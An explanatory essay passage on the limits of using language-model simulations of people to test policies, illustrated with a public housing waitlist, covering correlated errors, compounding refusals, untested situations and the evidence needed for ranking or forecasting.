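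Zheng and colleagues also show how a simulation can reproduce every individual choice rate and still reverse a policy's effect. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again and succeed if their second choices match. Player 1 always repeats the first choice. Without information about player 1's choice, player 2 also repeats their own, and they match half the time. Under the new policy, player 2 sees player 1's first choice. Human players copy it and always match, while the model picks the other number and never matches. Each player still chooses 1 half the time, whether player 2 is a human or the model, so a test of choice rates would find no difference between the two.

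Repeated choices can magnify a small error. Suppose real tenants refuse each flat they are offered 30% of the time and simulated tenants refuse 20% of the time, with each decision independent of the last. Of 1,000 real tenants, 27 would refuse three flats in a row, compared with 8 of 1,000 simulated tenants. But if 30% of real tenants refuse everything and the rest accept the first flat, 300 of the 1,000 would refuse three times. A model that treats each decision as independent could match the refusal rate for the first offer exactly and still underestimate how many tenants reach the back of the queue by a factor of eleven. The analysts therefore need data on the same tenants over several offers.

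A new rule can also put people in situations the analysts have never tested. *Memphis* (2026) uses a result from reinforcement learning called the simulation lemma to bound how far errors in a simulated environment can distort an agent's score. Each error is weighted by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. For the waitlist, a model's mistakes about third offers don't affect the results while the city makes only two offers, but they start to once the city adds a third, even though the same model passed the earlier tests.

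### A population with the same mistakes

When one model plays every tenant, the tenants share its mistakes. If 1,000 tenants each misjudged the waiting time in a different way, many of their errors would cancel out. But if the model accepts flats 10 percentage points too often, a simulation of 1,000 tenants will have about 100 too many acceptances, and a simulation of 10,000 will have about 1,000 too many. Zheng and colleagues found no significant improvement when they used 50% more simulated participants or twice as many.

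Shared reactions can be even more misleading than shared errors in the average. Suppose two buildings have 50 free flats each, and 100 applicants split evenly between them. The city then publishes waiting times, which are slightly shorter for the east building. Among real applicants, 60 apply there and 40 apply to the west building, so 90 flats are filled. If every simulated applicant reacts the same way, all 100 choose the east building and half the flats stay empty. The analysts would conclude that publishing waiting times does serious harm, when most of the predicted loss comes from the simulated applicants all reacting alike.

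Varied personas can help if they produce the right differences. Using several models can also help, though models trained on similar text may share many errors. A realistic total does not prove that the simulated individuals are right. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine models with people in a prisoner's dilemma played across a network. The selected model reproduced how cooperation fell early and later stabilised, but it did not consistently match behaviour at finer levels. Individual errors that cancel out in the total under one rule may not cancel out under another.

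### What each use requires

The analysts need the least evidence that a model behaves like real people when they use it to look for faults in a rule. Suppose a simulated tenant refuses a flat, leaves the list and immediately reapplies, which wipes out the refusal. The analysts can confirm this loophole by reading the rule, so it doesn't matter whether the model resembles real tenants. It even helps if the model is unusually good at finding loopholes. But the simulation can't show how many people would exploit the loophole, and a rule may have loopholes even if the model finds none.

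Generating hypotheses also requires fairly little accuracy from a simulation, provided that someone tests them afterwards. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to generate hypotheses or to screen designs for human studies until independent evidence shows that the effects are accurate. For example, the finding that simulated companies collude when they can talk is a good reason to run the game with more people and let them talk.

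To rank policies, the analysts need evidence that the model orders the effects of similar policies correctly. They could survey tenants about several rules and compare the resulting order with the model's. If the model's typical error on those rules is 4 points, it can't reliably rank two rules that it expects to raise acceptance by 8 and 6 points. The ranking is not ready to use if it changes with reasonable changes to the wording, the model or the simulated tenants' memory. Even a stable ranking could reflect a mistake that all the versions share. The simulation should also be more accurate than a direct forecast from the same model, which takes much less computation.

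If nobody has tested similar rules on people, Li and Ji suggest running small pilots or giving real participants hypothetical cases. If neither is possible, the analysts can edit the rule, for instance by turning a penalty for refusing into a reward, and check that the model responds sensibly. A sensible response shows only that the model has understood the rule, not how large the rule's effect would be.

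Forecasting take-up requires the most evidence, because both the levels and the effects have to be right, and the forecast needs a margin of error. Analysts need answers from some real applicants under the new rule so that they can statistically correct the model's estimate. They should also use the model to forecast the effect of an earlier rule change, using only information available beforehand, and compare the forecast with what applicants did. The results of that earlier change should have become public only after the model's training data ended, as in Vivalt's study. If the city adopts the new rule, its records from the first few months will be a better guide than the original forecast.

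Many studies provide much less than this. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 simulation studies, 15 of which judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour looked plausible. That may be enough for someone looking for loopholes, but a city deciding how many flats to build needs stronger evidence.

### When trials are not possible

Trials with real applicants would settle many of these questions, but some would take years and others would be wrong to run. Testing a worse rule for allocating kidneys could lead to deaths, and testing a harsh penalty for refusing flats could leave families homeless. A city can also simulate far more rules than it could test on real applicants. In Ji and colleagues' study, a simulation with 200 tenants took about half an hour and cost $8.

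Vivalt points out that where no trial exists, a forecast only has to improve on the guess officials would otherwise make. That is a fair standard, and the analysts can test whether the model meets it by asking housing officers to predict the same effects. The analysts may be able to use both sets of predictions, since Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

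But asking applicants what they think has value beyond improving a forecast. Bickley warns that simulated respondents have no real stake in the issue and may underrepresent minority views, especially those of groups that rarely appear in online text. GPT-4's predictions were also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican Americans than for others. Such a model probably represents people on a public housing waitlist less well.

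Even with a perfect forecast, the city would not know whether a rule was acceptable. A mother might take a damp flat because a second refusal would send her to the back of the queue. Her acceptance would count as a success for the penalty in the simulation, but she might say the city should repair the flat before offering it to anyone. She might also point out that offer letters go to an address she left months ago, a problem no one thought to include in the simulation.

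The city could use simulation to narrow 36 possible rules to three, and spend the money it saves on consulting applicants about those three. This is better than not consulting them at all, but by then the analysts will have discarded 33 rules using their own measure of success. Applicants would have more say if they helped choose that measure and the original list of rules.
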